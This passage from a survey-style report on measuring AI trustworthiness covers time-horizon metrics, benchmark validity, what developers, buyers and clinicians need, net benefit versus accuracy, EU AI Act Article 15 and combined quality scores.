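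The tasks are tidier than most real work because they are self-contained and a program can score them. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's data on its own research tasks show a much slower rise in the 80% horizon than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His comparison covers only June to October and involves a different kind of work, so it is better evidence about how widely the horizon applies than about whether METR measured it correctly.

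An 80% horizon also does not measure consistency on individual tasks, because it is based on average success across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, it would succeed in all six of METR's runs on about 34% of the tasks. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average success rate but would succeed in all six runs on only 1.6% of the tasks. A user who gives Claude Opus 4.5 a task at its 80% horizon of 27 minutes therefore cannot expect it to succeed in four of every five attempts at that task.

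## What practitioners and regulators ask for, and how far the indicators meet it

An indicator can be valid and repeatable but still be useless to the person making a decision. Several research groups have therefore asked people who build, buy and use AI systems what they need to know. Most of these studies had about 20 participants or fewer, so they are better evidence that a need exists than of how common it is.

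### Developers

Two early studies concerned explanations. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists working on AI products. They wrote a bank of questions that users might ask, such as why the system gave one answer and not another, and used it to look for gaps between research and practice. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) drew on interviews with roughly 30 people at about 20 organisations. Most explanations in use went to the organisations' own engineers rather than to the people affected by the model's decisions. The engineers wanted to find faults in the model, which requires a faithful explanation but not one that a layperson understands.

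*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on existing language models. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts in the field and 13 used automated tests. Twelve began with "vibe checks", informal trials in which they judged the output by feel. None ran a comprehensive set of benchmarks to evaluate a product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

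Practitioners who used a metric often chose it because it was easy to communicate. One data scientist picked the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found, because it was the easiest way to get a single number. Her colleagues could see whether it rose or fell without knowing how to calculate it.

The teams' main complaint was that they couldn't act on their results. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the fault may lie in the instructions, the documents the system retrieved or the model, and the team can't tell which from a lower score. One participant avoided the problem by linking every test to a requirement, so that a failed test showed which requirement the product had missed.

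Van der Maden and colleagues regard informal checks as a necessary response to unpredictable models rather than bad practice. They may be right, but their interviews can't show whether these checks catch as many faults as formal tests do. Developers and users can also disagree about what counts as a fault. In one trial, a voice assistant did something only roughly related to the request, which delighted the user but looked like a bug to the technical staff.

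Developers' needs also conflict. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), which draws on interviews with 12 practitioners, considers both whether a measuring tool is specific enough to one system and its use, and whether people can adapt it to other systems. PTB faced the same conflict when it conceded that explainability might need a catalogue of benchmarks instead of one measure.

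### Why developers distrust benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) supports some of the developers' doubts. In this review, 29 experts examined the validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024.

| Property of the benchmark | Share |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Uses a contested definition (among those with a definition) | 47.8% |
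| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Reports uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Comes with some evidence of validity | 53.4% |
| Includes a comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

The 16% figure matters to anyone choosing between models, because without a margin of error they can't tell whether one model's small lead is due to chance.

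Other problems concern the tasks. An exam that students sit without calculators uses convenient numbers, so a good score on it doesn't predict how well a model handles large ones. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, and a model that reasons correctly but gets the format wrong loses marks for reasoning.

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 53.4% also comes from a lenient count that includes benchmarks whose makers only argued that their design was closer to what users want.

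Researchers have since begun to quantify validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from two requirements: scores on several mathematics benchmarks should agree with each other, and the pattern of agreement should distinguish mathematics from other abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both requirements to 56 benchmarks.

### Buyers and auditors

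Buyers often receive no performance figures. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, has a form with 23 open questions for companies that want to sell them AI. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. In 21 of the forms, the vendor reported no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a metric. Others gave a figure such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing" without describing the test data. No vendor reported results on a public dataset.

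The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable register, so vendors use them partly as advertising. One vendor reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70% to 90%. A buyer can use that figure, but it does not show that the reports are correct. Vendors may disclose more in private negotiations.

The buyers wanted different things. A finance specialist cared about how a product would solve the city's problem, not how it worked. Others asked where the training data came from and whether the system would keep learning from the city's data. Many agencies lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers, so they often rely on security and quality certificates, which cover a company's practices but not its model's behaviour. For these buyers, getting any documented result matters much more than which of two versions of the calibration error is used.

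There is less evidence about auditors. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), four e-commerce practitioners worked through audit records and described what evidence they would need before acting on a finding. Four people from one industry can't represent auditors in general.

### Clinicians

Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* considered a heat map and a confidence level the most essential information from an AI system for chest X-rays. One was interested mainly in the heat map and only a little in the confidence level. Some also wanted to know why the system had reached its conclusion, which a heat map can't show. In a survey of 19 clinicians reported in *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging*, explainability ranked as the most important factor in trustworthiness.

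Doctors' interest in performance figures depends on the situation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) asked 19 medical providers what a system should display when a patient with severe blood loss may need a transfusion. Fifteen wanted the probability that the patient would receive one, and three wanted details of the model's performance. By contrast, a doctor quoted in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* wanted to know an X-ray tool's sensitivity and specificity, and what standard they were measured against, before she would trust it. These results are compatible, because doctors treating severe bleeding don't have time to read a validation report, but someone should read it before the hospital installs the system.

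Physicians in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* asked for error rates, reproducibility and the negative predictive value, which is the share of patients with a negative result who are healthy. A radiologist complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". Clinicians in *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* expected certified tools to be reliable. They did not want to study the methods in depth, but wanted to be able to look more closely when a result seemed doubtful. *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* reports that clinicians and members of the public in Northern Ireland wanted performance figures to be readily available.

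The information people ask for doesn't always help them. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a study with 16 healthcare professionals, concluded that showing uncertainty is not enough on its own and may be counterproductive unless carefully designed. At Feedzai, some explanations made reviewers more confident without reliably making them more accurate.

People may also not ask for something they need. Nine of the 19 clinicians in the cancer-imaging survey did not know how to check a model's robustness to adversarial changes. Interviews about needs probably understate the importance of such checks.

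The table sets the recurring needs beside the closest indicators.

| What people want to know | Closest indicator | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the system flag this image? | Faithfulness scores for heat maps | A reason, and a check of the map for this patient |
| How sure can I be with this patient? | Calibration plot, calibration error | Both describe groups of patients, not one person |
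| Can the system decline to answer? | Selective risk, detection of unusual inputs | Protection against confident errors |
| How often is it wrong here? | Sensitivity and specificity from external validation | Usually a test on the hospital's own patients |
| Will it give the same result again? | Flip probability, outcome consistency | Consistent errors score as well as consistent successes |
| Does it solve our problem? | Net benefit, for decisions with a clear threshold | Evidence of what people do with the output |
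| What should we repair? | Tests tied to single requirements | A general score that locates the fault |

### Net benefit and the essential clinical measures

Accuracy and calibration error don't show whether doctors make better decisions with a model than without it. Net benefit comes closer, and *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) recommends it among other measures. The paper appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*.

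The guidance covers models that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a tumour is malignant. It assesses 32 measures by two criteria. The first is that a measure is proper, as the Brier and log scores are. The second is that it is either purely statistical or correctly accounts for the costs of errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and the F1 score meets neither.

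Van Calster and colleagues consider four items essential:

- The AUROC, for how well the model ranks patients with the disease above those without it.
- A calibration plot, preferably a smooth curve.
- A measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, plotted over a range of decision thresholds (a decision curve).
- A plot of the stated probabilities, separately for patients with and without the disease.

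Net benefit starts from the probability t at which a doctor would act:

Net benefit = (true positives / patients) − (false positives / patients) × t / (1 − t)

If a doctor treats at a 10% probability of pneumonia, she accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each patient who needs one. A false alarm therefore costs a ninth of what a correct detection is worth. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and that two models flag everyone to whom they give a probability of at least 10%:

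| | Pneumonia found | False alarms | Accuracy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 220 | 20 | 90% | 0.218 |
| Model B | 280 | 80 | 90% | 0.271 |
| Treat everyone | 300 | 700 | 30% | 0.222 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0 |

The models have the same accuracy, but patients fare slightly worse if the doctor follows model A than if the doctor treats everyone. This is because model A is poorly calibrated near the threshold. It cleared 760 patients, giving each a probability of pneumonia below 10%, but 80 of them (10.5%) have it.

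A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model is clinically useful either. If 30% of patients have the condition, a model that gives every patient a probability of 30% has an ECE of zero. But it puts everyone above the 10% threshold, so its net benefit is the same as that of treating everyone. The AUROC doesn't measure calibration. Dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 leaves its AUROC unchanged, although no patient would then reach the threshold.

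Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on data from 894 women. At a 10% risk threshold for advanced surgery, ADNEX identified 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and wrongly flagged 164 benign ones. Its net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman advanced surgery. This small difference is equivalent to about 13 fewer unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women, after counting each missed tumour as heavily as nine unnecessary operations.

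ADNEX also underestimated the risk, since 23% more women had malignant tumours than it predicted. When the researchers corrected its probabilities, all the strictly proper scores improved, but accuracy and F1 got markedly worse. The correction raised sensitivity and lowered specificity at the 10% threshold. Accuracy gives a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation equal weight, so it fell even though the probabilities had improved.

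The F1 score also depends on which class counts as the event. For ADNEX, it is 0.82 if the event is "malignant" and 0.76 if it is "benign", although the predictions are the same. Yet *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, lists F1 among the metrics that hospitals should use. A radiology department could therefore follow European advice and still report a measure that Van Calster and colleagues warn against. The recommendations also call for testing on local patients, which matters more than the choice between these metrics.

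Net benefit requires someone to choose a threshold. For ADNEX, clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, and the model had a higher net benefit than either default strategy over that whole range. If two models' curves cross within the range, the choice between them depends on whose threshold is used. The calculation also assumes that doctors follow the model's classification, which an experiment would have to test.

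According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, decision curves are still rare in studies of machine learning for cardiac surgery, so there is no evidence that most published models in this field would improve decisions.

*Metrics for artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026) presents a taxonomy of 207 metrics, part of the radiology project ROADMAP. Each entry has a definition and references, plus formulas, synonyms and numerical limits where they apply. The taxonomy links each metric to one or more of 18 performance criteria, such as calibration, and software can use it to check whether a report on a model is complete. It could prevent confusion between metrics that share a name, such as the two called smooth ECE, but a clear definition doesn't make a metric valid for a given decision.

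### Article 15 and the technical standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, recruitment and lending, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers must protect them, where appropriate, against attacks such as adversarial inputs and manipulated training data.

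The article sets no numerical threshold, prescribes no metric and does not mention calibration. A provider could meet the duty to declare accuracy by reporting the 90% accuracy of either model in the pneumonia example, and a hospital would not learn which one misses 80 patients. The Act deals with explanations separately in Article 13, which requires that organisations using a high-risk system can interpret its output, and Article 86, which gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation.

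Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. If a provider follows one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume the system meets the requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten topics, including accuracy and robustness, by April 2025. The bodies missed that date, and at the end of 2025 the Official Journal still listed no harmonised standards for the Act. In its 2025 call, EURAMET said the lack of accepted metrics was holding back technical standards.

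Existing documents mostly settle terms and procedures:

- ISO/IEC 24029 concerns the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess it. Part 2 (2023) describes how to use the formal methods.
- DIN SPEC 92005 (2024), a German specification, defines terms for uncertainty in machine learning and gives guidance on quantifying it.
- DIN SPEC 92001-3 (2023) is a guide to explainability over a system's life cycle and to the needs of different groups of people.

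None of these sets a general pass mark, such as a maximum calibration error or a minimum robust accuracy. In *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for NPL, Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) write that agreed metrics exist for many basic aspects of performance, but ways to assess explainability are not yet widely accepted. One reason they give is that two clinicians may judge the same explanation differently.

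A threshold would be of little use without a fixed measurement procedure. If a regulator set a limit for the ECE but left the number of bins open, some developers could pass by choosing a number that gives a low enough ECE. A single limit for all uses would also be hard to justify, because an error rate that is tolerable for sorting holiday photographs could be dangerous in an emergency department.

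### Whether the qualities improve together

Regulation would be easier if a model that did well on one quality usually did well on the others. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this on 326 image classifiers using nine measures, including calibration error and three kinds of robustness. They left out explainability because its score depends on the explanation method as well as the model.

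Many of the measures were correlated. More accurate models tended to be more robust to adversarial changes and to do better on other kinds of pictures, such as sketches. (The researchers call the latter out-of-domain robustness, but it is closer to generalisation as defined here.) However, calibration error had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy or with robustness to adversarial changes or corruptions. Adversarial robustness also had no statistically significant correlation with performance on corrupted images or on other kinds of pictures.

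The table shows how differently a change to a model can affect these qualities. Each row compares standard models with matching ones that have the change. The robustness and generalisation values are shares of ordinary accuracy, so 1.00 means no loss.

| Change | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial changes | Corruptions | Other kinds of pictures | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.0056 → 0.0068 |
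| A long training recipe (A1) | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.52 → 0.31 | 0.0044 → 0.0030 |
| Adding a language model to match images with labels | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |
| Pretraining without labels, then fine-tuning | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 |

Some of the small differences could be due to chance, but others are large. The A1 recipe made models far more resistant to adversarial changes but nearly useless on corrupted images. Adding a language model removed the loss on other kinds of pictures but made the calibration error almost eight times as large. The calibration values combine the ECE with a second measure, so they aren't comparable with the example detector's 0.05. Only the last change improved accuracy and the results in all three of the next columns, but it did not improve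 calibration.

The correlations also don't prove that improving one quality will improve another. Hesse and colleagues found that larger training sets raise most of the measures, which could produce a correlation between two qualities that have no direct effect on each other. The adversarial figures come from two fairly simple searches, but the researchers report very similar conclusions with AutoAttack.

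### Combined scores

A single overall score is convenient, but it can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a tester rates two models on the four qualities from 0 to 1:

| | Explainability | Uncertainty | Generalisation | Robustness | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.3 |
| Model D | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

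Model C has the better ordinary average despite its poor robustness. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four values and takes the fourth root, penalises low values more and puts model D slightly ahead. Model C would win on the geometric mean too if its robustness were 0.4. The ranking also depends on the weights. With the ordinary average, model D wins only if robustness counts more than 1.5 times as much as each of the other qualities.

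Hesse and colleagues propose a more careful combination, the QUBA score. It expresses each of their nine measures as a number of standard deviations above or below the average model, then takes a weighted mean. This puts the measures on a common scale, and users can change the weights. With the default weights, models with similar scores can still differ greatly on a single measure. Hiera-B-Plus came second of the 326 models with a score of 1.03, and ConvNeXtV2-B came third with 0.96, but ConvNeXtV2-B's calibration error was 0.0023, less than a fifth of Hiera-B-Plus's 0.0130. ConvNeXtV2-B is probably the better choice for anyone who relies on the predicted probabilities.

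A buyer can instead set a minimum score for every quality that matters and compare only the models that pass. A minimum of 0.5 for robustness would exclude model C, however well it scores on the other qualities. The minimum has to come from the intended use, so an insurer worried about tampering and a radiologist worried about grainy images would set different minimums.
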